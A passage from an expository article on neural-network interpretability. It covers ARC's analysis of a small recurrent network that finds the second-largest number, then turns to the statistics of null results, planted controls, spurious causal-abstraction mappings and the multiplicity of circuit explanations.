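Each neuron depends equally on both input positions, because it measures how much one number exceeds the other. With only positive impulses, the neurons appear to align perfectly one-to-one with the positions, since both have an inverse participation ratio of 1 and each peaks at a different position, but negative impulses swap the peaks.

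The trained version has the same pattern of signs and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences. ARC can derive this error rate from the weights. Without biases, the difference between the two scores is a linear function of x₀ and x₁ within each of six wedges of the plane. The answer is always right in four wedges. In the other two, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ should be equal in size, but training made them equal only to about 1 part in 2,048. The mismatch gives wrong answers in about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, or 1 in 13,000.

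ARC treats an explanation of a network as a calculation of this kind, which estimates the network's performance from its weights instead of from examples. ARC also measures, in bits, how much the calculation relies on lucky facts. Checking a sign that could have gone either way adds one bit, and checking that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2,048 adds 11. The total for the whole argument is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and therefore considers the network fully understood.

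The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and has 32 weights. It answers correctly 98.5% of the time. Going through every linear region separately would no longer count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together. Estimating the accuracy this way is roughly as efficient as testing the network on random sequences. ARC believes it more or less understands this network too, and has built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

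### Five neurons in the larger network

The network with 16 hidden neurons reads ten numbers and has 432 weights. It finds the second-largest number in 95.3% of random Gaussian sequences, compared with 10% for guessing. ARC rescaled the network's neurons, which leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, and then found five neurons that receive strong connections only from the input and each other.

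Rounding these weights to 0, 1 or −1 gives simple rules. In the table, x is the number the network is reading, and aᵢ is the activation of neuron i before the network reads x.

| Neuron | New activation |
|---|---|
| 2 | ReLU(a₂ + a₄) |
| 4 | ReLU(x − a₂ − a₄) |
| 6 | ReLU(a₂ − x) |
| 7 | ReLU(a₂ + a₄ − x) |
| 1 | ReLU(a₂ + a₄ + a₆ − a₇ − x) |

Neurons 2 and 4 track the running maximum, M, which is the largest number so far, or 0 if all of them have been negative. Suppose a₂ + a₄ equals M before the network reads x. Neuron 2 then takes the value M, the maximum before x, and neuron 4 takes the value ReLU(x − M), the amount by which x raises the maximum, or 0 if it doesn't. The new activations add up to M + ReLU(x − M), which is the larger of M and x, the new maximum. Both activations and M start at 0, so the sum equals the running maximum at every step.

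Neuron 7 subtracts x from the old maximum, so it measures how far the latest number is below that maximum. Neuron 6 does nearly the same, but its comparison leaves out the number just before the latest, because neuron 6 receives input only from neuron 2, whose old activation does not yet include that number.

For neuron 1, let y be the previous number, and let K be the maximum that neuron 6 used at the previous step, including y. Before the network reads x, a₆ is K − y and a₇ is M − y. The rule for neuron 1 then simplifies, because

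M + (K − y) − (M − y) − x = K − x.

Neuron 1's activation is therefore ReLU(K − x). Since K leaves out the number just before y, neuron 1 leaves out the number two steps before the latest. ARC calls such quantities leave-one-out maxima.

The short sequence 3, 5, 4, 1 shows the rules at work:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
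| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

After the last step, neuron 7 has the activation 5 − 1 = 4. Neuron 6 leaves out the 4, but the maximum is still 5, so its activation is also 4. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5, so the largest remaining number is 4 and neuron 1's activation is 4 − 1 = 3. Since this is lower than neuron 7's activation, the omitted number must be the largest. Adding the last input, 1, to 3 gives the second-largest number, 4.

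All five neurons work relative to the position the network has just read. For example, Neuron 6 leaves out position 4 when the network has just read position 5, and position 8 when it has just read position 9. The network always answers after ten numbers, so each neuron has a fixed relation to particular positions then.

### The impulse test on these neurons

The following results are calculated from ARC's approximate formulas, not measured. The trained weights are close to 0, 1 and −1 but not equal to them, so real activations would differ somewhat. The table gives each neuron's activation after the final step, with the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of its response to an impulse of 1.

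| Neuron | Formula after the last number | Impulse of 1 | IPR | Impulse of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | max(0, x₀, …, x₈) | 1 at positions 0–8 | 0.11 | 0 everywhere |
| 4 | max(0, x₀, …, x₉) − max(0, x₀, …, x₈) | 1 at position 9 only | 1.00 | 0 everywhere |
| 6 | max(0, x₀, …, x₇, x₉) − x₉ | 1 at positions 0–7 | 0.13 | 1 at position 9 only |
| 7 | max(0, x₀, …, x₉) − x₉ | 1 at positions 0–8 | 0.11 | 1 at position 9 only |
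| 1 | max(0, x₀, …, x₆, x₈, x₉) − x₉ | 1 at positions 0–6 and 8 | 0.13 | 1 at position 9 only |

Neuron 4 signals a new maximum. It falsely appears to be a perfect detector for position 9 when tested with a lone positive impulse, because an impulse there is always a new maximum when everything before it is zero. On ordinary sequences, the neuron is active only when the last number is positive and the largest of the ten, which happens about 10% of the time. For example, if the last number is 1.5, the activation is 0.5 when the earlier maximum is 1 and zero when it is 2.

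Testing pairs of impulses reveals the mistake. With impulses of 1 at positions 3 and 9, the last number equals the earlier maximum but doesn't exceed it, so neuron 4 outputs 0. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, as it is for all nine pairs that include position 9. Each earlier position can therefore suppress the neuron, although none of them activates it.

A search for peaks would make the opposite error with neurons 6 and 1. It would discard them because their scores of 0.13 are below the average of 0.25 for random profiles over ten positions. Yet neuron 6 does single out position 8, because its activation after the final step can depend on every number except x₈. Neuron 1 has the same relation to position 7. Both neurons also give no response to a positive impulse at position 9, but only because they subtract the last number.

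Their silence at positions 8 and 7 becomes a peak when a researcher compares neurons. The activation of neuron 7 minus that of neuron 6 is

max(0, x₀, …, x₉) − max(0, x₀, …, x₇, x₉).

For an impulse of 1, this difference is 1 at position 8 and zero everywhere else. In general, it is the amount by which x₈ exceeds the second-largest number, or zero if x₈ isn't the largest. Subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 7 gives the corresponding margin for position 7, and neuron 4 alone gives it for position 9. The network therefore has a clear signal for "the largest number is at position 8", but along a direction that combines two neurons. Like neuron 4, this direction would fail a test of whether it represents the number at its position, since it is zero whenever another number is larger.

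Neurons 2 and 7 respond identically to a single positive impulse. A negative impulse at position 9 distinguishes them because it activates neuron 7 but not neuron 2. Two positive impulses also distinguish them if one is at position 9. For example, with impulses of 1 at positions 3 and 9, neuron 2's activation is 1 and neuron 7's is 0. On ordinary sequences, their activations almost always differ because neuron 7 subtracts the last number and neuron 2 ignores it.

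This subtraction matters more than it appears from the table. The largest of nine or ten Gaussian numbers varies much less between sequences than a single number does. By a rough calculation, the last number (position 9) explains about 70% of the variance of neurons 6, 7 and 1 on Gaussian sequences. All three therefore correlate most strongly with position 9, although positive impulses there produce no response. Testing with ordinary inputs would reveal this link but might miss what distinguishes the three neurons from each other.

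### What the five neurons cannot tell the network

For single positive impulses, the five neurons produce only four different patterns:

| Position of the impulse | Neurons 2, 4, 6, 7, 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 8 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 9 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 cannot distinguish the first seven positions from each other. This also holds for ordinary sequences whose two largest numbers both lie in positions 0 to 6, which make up 7/10 × 6/9, or about 47%, of all sequences. Neuron 2 then holds the maximum, neuron 4 holds zero, and neurons 6, 7 and 1 all hold the maximum minus the last number. These values do not show where either of the two largest numbers is. The network could not reach 95.3% accuracy if it had to guess in almost half of all cases, so the other 11 neurons must carry the missing information. The five neurons can still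 contribute to that information by sending signals to the others at earlier steps.

Continuing the series could cover the remaining positions. Neuron 6 uses the earlier activation of neuron 2, and neuron 1 uses the earlier activation of neuron 6, so a further neuron could use neuron 1 to leave out the number three steps back. ARC extended the idea in a hand-built network that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima and finds the second-largest number 99% of the time. But this network has 22 hidden neurons and, by the same formula as before, 726 weights.

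Leave-one-out maxima alone are also not enough to locate the second-largest number. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, 1, leaving out each number in turn gives the maxima 5, 4, 5 and 5. The sequence 4, 5, 3, 1 gives the same four maxima, although its second-largest number is at position 0 instead of position 2. The ten maxima identify the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but a network needs some further signal to find the second-largest number's position.

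The trained network has six fewer neurons than the hand-built one, so it can't contain a separate copy of each hand-built neuron. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. The five neurons with simple formulas have few strong connections, while most of the remaining 11 have many. ARC also did not account for the errors from rounding the weights, and notes that these errors become more important for more complicated neurons.

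By ARC's own standard, its explanation of this network is therefore incomplete. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could by running it on random sequences. This is harder than it may sound, because running the network takes very little compute. With 10,000 random sequences, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if anyone matched this efficiency for most of its larger AlgZoo networks.

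### What readers found

Two readers worked on the problem and reported their progress in the comments on ARC's post. Their findings are informal and have not been peer-reviewed.

One of them, in the discussion under ARC's post, studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. For each neuron, this reader predicted the total input from other hidden neurons, before the effect of the new number, as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The weights depended on how long ago the largest number had occurred. The prediction explained 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% in some subsets of the data.

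ARC's formulas explain most of this result. Before the new number arrives, neuron 7 always receives the running maximum. Neuron 6 receives the same value unless the latest number is the largest, when it receives the second-largest instead (or zero if that is negative). Neuron 1 switches to the second-largest when the largest number came one step earlier. The fit suggests that neuron 8, which ARC's formulas do not cover, also combines the two largest numbers, depending on when the largest occurred. The reader had not looked at ten of the neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

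Keane studied the whole network, mostly with simplified inputs. In some tests he set every number except the largest to zero, which amounts to an impulse test. In others he kept only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes on these inputs. He found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, and concluded that the network uses all of them.

He does not break these losses down by the position of the correct answer. The rounded rules show how one neuron can matter at every position. If neuron 2 is fixed at zero and the input is 3, 5, 4, 1, neuron 4 has the activations 3, 2, 2, 0 instead of 3, 2, 0, 0. It responds to the 4 as a new maximum because the network no longer stores the 5. Without neuron 2, the network loses its running maximum wherever the largest number occurs, although neuron 2 does not stand for any one position.

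Keane divided most of the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", and treated neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. He noticed that when the second of the two non-zero numbers arrives, all the comparators switch off if it is the larger one. If the larger number came first, a different set of comparators switches off for each possible distance between the two numbers.

The formulas for neurons 6, 7 and 1 produce the beginning of this pattern. Suppose the largest number is 5, the second-largest is 4, and the rest are zero. The table gives the activations when the later of the two nonzero numbers arrives.

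| Order | Distance | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 before 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 before 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 before 4 | 3 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 before 5 | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 6 is off at a distance of one because it leaves out the 5, and neuron 1 is off at a distance of two for the same reason. The network needs other neurons to tell apart distances of three or more. In this part of the network, the useful information is in which neurons are off, so a researcher who looked only for strong responses would miss it.

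### Position as an angle

The distance between the two numbers helps only if the network also encodes how long ago they appeared. Keane proposes that the hidden state does this by rotating. A large number sets off a pattern of activations that keeps turning as the network reads further numbers, so the final angle depends on how many steps have passed. The output weights then convert this angle into scores for the ten positions. The state follows a spiral, much as a phoneme's contribution does in the word-repeating network, but this network has to output a position rather than the item at that position.

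A made-up example shows how two coordinates can be enough to distinguish ten positions. Suppose each number enters as an arrow pointing in a fixed direction, and the arrow turns by 36 degrees at every later step. At the end, the arrow from position 9 has turned by 0 degrees, the one from position 8 by 36 degrees, and the one from position 0 by 324 degrees, so every position has its own angle. The output layer scores each position by how far the arrow extends in that position's direction. For an arrow of length 1 from position 6, the score is 1 for position 6, 0.81 for positions 5 and 7, and lower for the rest.

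Neither coordinate stands for a position. The response profile of the first coordinate is a complete wave. Its values are 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1 for positions 9 down to 4, and the remaining positions repeat the middle values in reverse order. Its inverse participation ratio is 0.15, lower than for a typical random profile. Because activations in a ReLU network can't be negative, such a coordinate has to be a mixture of several neurons. A search for single neurons that each stand for a position would therefore find none, even though the position is easy to read from the angle.

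Two large numbers create an additional problem, because the network has to name the position of the smaller one. According to Keane, the final hidden states are very similar whether the largest number is at position 3 and the second-largest at position 6, or the other way round. He describes the difference between them as an offset:

offset(m, s) = f(m) − f(s),

where m is the position of the largest number, s is the position of the second-largest, and f gives a list of numbers for each position. Exchanging m and s reverses the sign of the offset. Its effect on the scores is to lower the score for the position of the largest number and raise the score for that of the second-largest. The offset is about a quarter as large as the main spiral. It occupies roughly two dimensions that largely overlap with those of the spiral, and it also traces an approximate spiral of its own.

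Keane later tried to derive this behaviour from the weights. Once the active neurons at each step are known, the steps are linear and several can be combined into a single matrix. He reports that the set of active neurons is quite stable after an impulse. This gave him 90 matrices, one for each combination of positions for the two numbers. Each matrix maps the hidden state when the later number arrives to the hidden state at the end.

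| | Largest number first | Largest number second |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest eigenvalue | 0.76–1.05 | 1.37–2.91 |
| Variance of the scores explained | 94–98% by three directions | 87–93% by one direction |

The largest eigenvalue indicates roughly how strongly a matrix would amplify the state if the network applied it repeatedly. The second row supports the claim that the output depends on only a few directions in the 16-dimensional hidden state. The first row suggests that the network behaves quite differently in the two orders, as Keane concludes. It is not obvious how this fits with his earlier description, in which the main spiral has the same shape in both orders.

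A rotating code is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the running maxima, which anyone can check by following five rounded rules. Most of the evidence for the rotating code comes from observing activations on inputs with only two non-zero numbers, where the network's usual mistakes do not occur. An intervention would be more convincing. If the network encodes position as an angle, rotating the relevant part of the hidden state by the angle of one step should move the network's answer by one position. Keane does not report such a test in his comments. Someone replying to his description of the spiral asked him to turn the argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require deriving the patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

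These findings also may not hold for other networks, which could have the same running maxima in different neurons or solve the task in another way. ARC trained this network before it standardised its code. It thinks the official AlgZoo network of the same size is probably fairly similar, but has not analysed it.

No more complete analysis of the 16-neuron network seems to have appeared since. The later posts on ARC's website are about other work. Later in 2026, ARC announced a contest for estimation methods and wrote that designing good ones for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models". The contest instead uses networks with random weights and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. ARC hopes to develop methods for these networks first and then adapt them to each step of training.

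## What a failed search shows

If a researcher checks every neuron in a trained network and finds none that stands for a single input position, the result could support at least four claims. They range in strength from "no neuron peaks at one position" to "the network does not represent position", and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test it needs | A network where this claim is true and the next one is false |
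|---|---|---|
| No neuron peaks at a single position | Response profiles of all neurons, for both signs and several sizes of impulse | Two neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ |
| No small group of neurons carries a position | Probes and swaps limited to k neurons, for every small k | A copying network with 100 neurons and a random rotation |
| No linear subspace carries a position | Linear probes and distributed alignment search | A network with an onion code |
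| The network does not represent position | A comparison of hidden states for inputs that differ only in order | – |

Swapping a group of neurons is one way of swapping a linear subspace, so if swaps fail for every linear subspace, they also fail for every group of neurons. The reverse doesn't hold. In the rotated copying network with 100 neurons, for example, a single direction recovers the content of position 3 exactly, but ten neurons picked at random explain only about 10% of its variance.

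### When a network must represent position

The strongest of the four claims can't be true of a network that solves a task that requires information about position. Suppose two lists are identical except that K and A have swapped places. If both left a recurrent network in the same final state, it would produce the same output for both and get at least one wrong.

The argument also works for a network that makes some mistakes. A list of nine random tokens from 30 symbols contains 9 × log₂ 30, or 44.2 bits. Suppose a network repeats 97% of such lists correctly. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, someone who knew the final state would be uncertain about the list by at most 0.19 + 0.03 × 44.2 = 1.5 bits, where 0.19 is the entropy of an event with a probability of 3%. The state must therefore contain at least 42.6 bits about the list. Someone who knew the nine tokens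 but not their order could be uncertain by up to 18.5 bits, so a state that contained no information about order could not support this accuracy.

Some philosophers say a representation must do more than carry information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses three conditions: a state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The final state of a list-repeating network meets all three. For example, when Csordás and colleagues added the difference between two tokens' patterns to the state, the network usually output a token that had not been in that place in the list. The philosophical paper also notes that a representation could be a set of points in the space of hidden activations, rather than a neuron or a set of neurons.

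A network may not record the positions of its inputs if its task doesn't require them. For example, a network that only adds up its inputs can reach the same state after 1, 2 as after 2, 1. Comparing the network's states for many such pairs tests this directly.

### Other explanations for a null result

Even the weakest claim doesn't follow automatically, because a search can come up empty for several reasons.

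| Possible explanation | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The test is too insensitive | It also misses alignment that the researcher has built into a similar network |
| The inputs are unsuitable | Neurons match positions when the researcher changes one position at a time in ordinary inputs |
| Several neurons duplicate each other | Removing one does little, but removing all of them causes errors at one position |
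| Positions share neurons | Small groups of neurons identify a position, although no single neuron does |
| The code is rotated | A linear subspace carries the position, but small groups of neurons do not |
| The code is non-linear | Linear searches fail, but another decoder recovers the position |

A search can fail because the test is insensitive, as an experiment by Sutter and colleagues illustrates. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on Geiger and colleagues' equality task, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. They then looked for a part of the hidden state that held a copy of the first object. Swaps had the predicted effect only about half the time, no better than guessing, whether they searched for groups of neurons, linear subspaces or non-linear features. Further experiments suggested that the hidden state still encoded the object, and that their non-linear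 search was not flexible enough to find it. The failed search therefore does not show that the network discards the object after comparing it with its partner.

The inputs can suggest a role that a neuron doesn't have or hide one that it does. Lone positive impulses made one of ARC's neurons look like a detector for position 9 and hid the roles of others.

Duplicate neurons mainly affect ablation, and a researcher has to remove neurons in groups to find them. In a network with 16 hidden neurons, a researcher can feasibly test all 65,536 subsets.

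The replacement value also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting a neuron's activation to zero against replacing it with its value on another input (resampling). The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons in language models, so a null result from only one of them is hard to interpret.

When positions share neurons, as the variables of a logical formula do, single-neuron scores can be low even though the code is exact and easy to read. Counting the neurons a probe needs helps distinguish a shared code from a rotated one.

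A failed search can have several explanations at once. Checking the test's sensitivity first makes sense, because until that is known, a failure at any other step could also be due to the method.

### How much a null result should change one's mind

The effect of a null result depends on how often the test would have succeeded if alignment were present. Let p be the probability of alignment before the test, d the probability that the test detects alignment when it exists, and f the probability of a false positive. After a null result, the probability of alignment is

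(1 − d)p / [(1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)].

Suppose the researcher starts by giving alignment a 50% chance, and the test's false-positive rate is 5%. If the test detects alignment only 30% of the time when it is present, a null result lowers the probability of alignment to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.475), or 42%.

| Detection rate | Probability of alignment after a null result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
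| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

A failed search with an insensitive test can thus be nearly useless, even if a success would be informative. If a researcher initially gave alignment a probability of only 10%, a failed search with the 30% test would lower this to 7.6%. Almost all of the researcher's confidence that alignment is absent would come from the starting assumption, not the test.

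A second insensitive test helps if its misses are independent of the first test's. Two independent null results from tests with 30% sensitivity lower the probability from 50% to 35%. In practice, the misses are often related. For example, two impulse tests that use only positive impulses will miss the same neurons.

All these probabilities concern one trained network. A claim about what training produces needs several networks with different random starting weights. If a share q of such networks were aligned and the test were perfect, the probability of finding none in five would be (1 − q)⁵. This probability is 5% when q is 0.45, so five null results give an upper limit of about 45% on the share of aligned networks, at 95% confidence. Ten null results reduce the limit to 26% and thirty reduce it to 10%. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 59.

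These limits are too optimistic if the test can miss alignment. A test that detects 30% of aligned networks would give five null results in a row 17% of the time, even if every network were aligned.

Variation between seeds is common enough for this to matter. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 gated recurrent networks that had learned to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, all with 100% accuracy. By the paper's criterion, the circuit that carried the answer had two hidden neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Someone who studied five of these networks, chosen at random, would have an 11% chance of missing the two-neuron solution.

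### Planting alignment

A researcher can estimate the detection rate by planting alignment in networks and counting how often the test finds it. The simplest way to plant alignment is to set the weights by hand so that each neuron copies one position. These networks should otherwise resemble the one under study, with the same number of neurons, activation function and kind of input.

Perfect plants are too easy to find. A more useful series weakens the alignment step by step. Suppose each neuron has a weight of 1 from its own position and weights of size w from the other nine:

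| Size of the other weights, w | Inverse participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |

Random weights from ten positions score 0.25 on average, with a lot of variation, so the weakest alignment in the table would be hard to detect with this score. Yet in the network with that alignment, the neuron's own position explains 55% of its variance on independent inputs, and each of the others explains only 5%. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against alignment of this strength.

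The number of planted networks limits how precisely the researcher can estimate the detection rate. If the test succeeds on 19 of 20, the best estimate is 95%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 78%. Suppose alignment was as likely as not before the test, and the false-positive rate is 5%. The probability of alignment after a null result is then 5% if the detection rate is 95%, but 19% if it is 78%.

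Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used a large set of networks with planted algorithms to check a different kind of test, for whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first identifying the algorithm. The task was to decide whether a sequence of ten numbers contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and turned each into the weights of a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same program.

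The score was high when two networks shared a program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting program and a counting program. Because the variants differed in everything except the program, the control covered far more cases than six hand-built networks would have. A similar set of variants for testing input positions would vary the order of the neurons, their scale and the number of duplicates.

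Networks that develop the property through training are a more realistic control than networks with hand-set weights. The networks without feedback served as this control in the repeat task, although nobody knew in advance that the search would succeed on them.

### Showing that an effect is small

Failing to find a significant difference from chance does not show that there is no difference, though it is often read that way. To support a claim of no difference, a researcher has to decide beforehand the smallest amount of alignment that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest. The researcher can then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect of that size or larger.

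Suppose the researcher compares each network's average inverse participation ratio with the average for random rotations of the same activations, and decides that an excess of 0.15 would matter. The table shows two made-up experiments with five networks each.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation between networks | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Upper 95% limit for the average excess | 0.10 | 0.18 |

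Neither excess differs significantly from zero. In experiment A, the upper limit is below 0.15, so the researcher can conclude that the average excess is too small to matter. Experiment B is inconclusive because the data are compatible with an excess of 0.15. If an unusually low score would also matter, the researcher needs a second test with a lower limit.

Ruling out a smaller difference takes more data. Halving the distance between the true effect and the limit usually quadruples the number of samples needed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports an inverse-square law of this kind for the amount of data needed to check claims about circuits, including 66 claims about language models.

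The effect being tested also has to match the claim. Suppose a network with 16 neurons and ten positions has one perfectly aligned neuron, which scores 1, while the other 15 score 0.25. The average is 0.30, which is 0.05 above the average for random profiles. An equivalence test with a limit of 0.15 could show that the average excess is small, but the statement "no neuron stands for a single position" would be false. To test that statement, the researcher should use the highest score in each network or the number of neurons above a threshold.

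### Searches that succeed anywhere

Researchers might respond to a null result by allowing a more flexible search. This reduces the risk of missing a code but raises the risk of finding one that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted search can match any algorithm to any network. The main assumptions are that the network does the task, that different inputs never produce the same hidden state, and that every possible output has some hidden state that would produce it. Many networks roughly satisfy the last two.

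The search can be thought of as building a lookup table. Because every input leaves a unique hidden state, the table can map the states to their inputs, the inputs to the output the proposed algorithm would give after a swap, and that output to a state that makes the network produce it. The table can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. For the equality task, their non-linear search used a network of ten invertible layers. A search for linear subspaces worked well in early layers and much worse in the third, but this difference disappeared with the non-linear search. A non-linear search also produced the predicted output more than 80% of the time on networks with random weights, where guessing would give 50%.

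The next tests used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this, but the search matched the algorithm to the smaller models too. In the largest model, an eight-layer search succeeded almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Searches for linear subspaces improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

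The search with non-linear mappings had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred during fitting. Testing on new tokens, not just new combinations of familiar ones, is therefore a useful safeguard, as is running the same search on an untrained network.

The main reply is that researchers don't have to allow every mapping. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of mappings, and argues that the choice should depend on what we want from an explanation. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is good reason to think the code is linear. But the onion code was not linear, and researchers usually don't know in advance what kind of code a network uses.

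Linear searches can also give false positives. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 1 if position 3 holds a K and −1 if it doesn't, but has no outgoing weights. The network answers "yes" if neuron 2 is positive and "no" if it is negative. One input gives the state (−1, −0.5) and another gives (1, −0.5), so the answer to both is "no". Swapping either neuron alone from the second run into the first leaves the answer unchanged. The researcher then swaps the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The first state becomes (0, 0.5), and the answer changes to "yes". This change wrongly suggests that the network uses the K at position 3, although neuron 1, which detects the K, has no effect on the answer.

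Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe this problem in *Parasite Features* (2026) and give conditions under which it can occur with invertible linear mappings and, more rarely, with rotations. In one experiment, they made up a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Their search found a language model feature that seemed to implement the rule.

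A second experiment looked for a more plausible feature, which Llama 3.1 8B might use to store whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. A search that used only rotations could not find such a feature, but one that also allowed a linear change to two coordinates did. The researchers then removed those two dimensions from the model's hidden state. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Although the feature could change the answer, the small drop is strong evidence that the model barely relies on it. It is not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, as the researchers acknowledge.

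A comparison search used ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform. There, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb. In the spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

This suggests a check on any subspace that a search finds for an input position. For example, removing the subspace for position 3 should cause errors at position 3. If the network still recalls that position correctly, the swap may have worked through a different mechanism.

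### Many explanations for one network

Even a search limited to individual neurons can return more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They worked in two directions. In one, they listed all the parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 such circuits. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with all the activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

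In the other direction, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under swaps. They found 159 mappings, some for each algorithm, that always gave the predicted output.

The number of explanations increased quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

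These results leave a neuron's response profile unambiguous, because anyone who repeats the measurement will get the same numbers. The neuron's role in an algorithm can still be ambiguous. Two researchers could agree that a neuron responds only to position 3 but disagree about whether the network uses it to store an item or to compare that item with another. A null result also applies only to the algorithm the researcher had in mind, since neurons that don't behave like steps in one algorithm may behave like steps in another.

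Méloux and colleagues consider accepting multiple explanations as long as each lets researchers predict and control the network. They also consider preferring the simplest explanation, but they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. A third suggestion is to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same observations.

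They leave open whether the problem disappears in large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its alternative circuits were just different descriptions of the same thing and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

Successful swaps in a transformed space have a related limitation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

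### From small networks to large ones

Many researchers concluded that single neurons were a poor basis for explaining language models and replaced them with features learned by sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion depended on where and how earlier studies measured the neurons.

Each layer of a transformer contains a block called an MLP, which has a wide set of hidden neurons and a matrix that combines their activations into a shorter output vector. Earlier comparisons used the entries of this output vector, but no activation function acts on those entries separately, so the vector has no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues measured the hidden neurons instead, they needed about 100 times fewer units to explain the same behaviour. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance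 reduced the number further.

They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. To evaluate a set of neurons, they fixed all the others at their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also tried fixing only the chosen neurons, which should remove the preference. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both measures, as few as with sparse autoencoders.

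The finding corrects a null result that came from an insensitive test, but it doesn't show one-to-one alignment. It involved a small group of two hundred neurons, and the task concerned grammatical number rather than input positions. Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron separately at each token, so their circuits involve particular neurons at particular points in a sentence. A small network can lack aligned neurons even if small groups of neurons control a behaviour in a large model.

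Size can change the code even when the task and architecture stay the same. In the repeat task, conclusions drawn only from the small networks would have been wrong about the large ones. Csordás and colleagues warn against concluding that awkward codes disappear with size, because language models have to represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small hidden state and could face the same pressure to compress. The researchers have not tested this.

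A network's size relative to its task may be what matters. If so, a small network with an easy task could be a better guide to a large model than you would expect from its neuron count. But transformers can look back at earlier tokens through attention, so they don't have to fit a whole list into one state, and the problem that produced the onion code may not arise in the same form.

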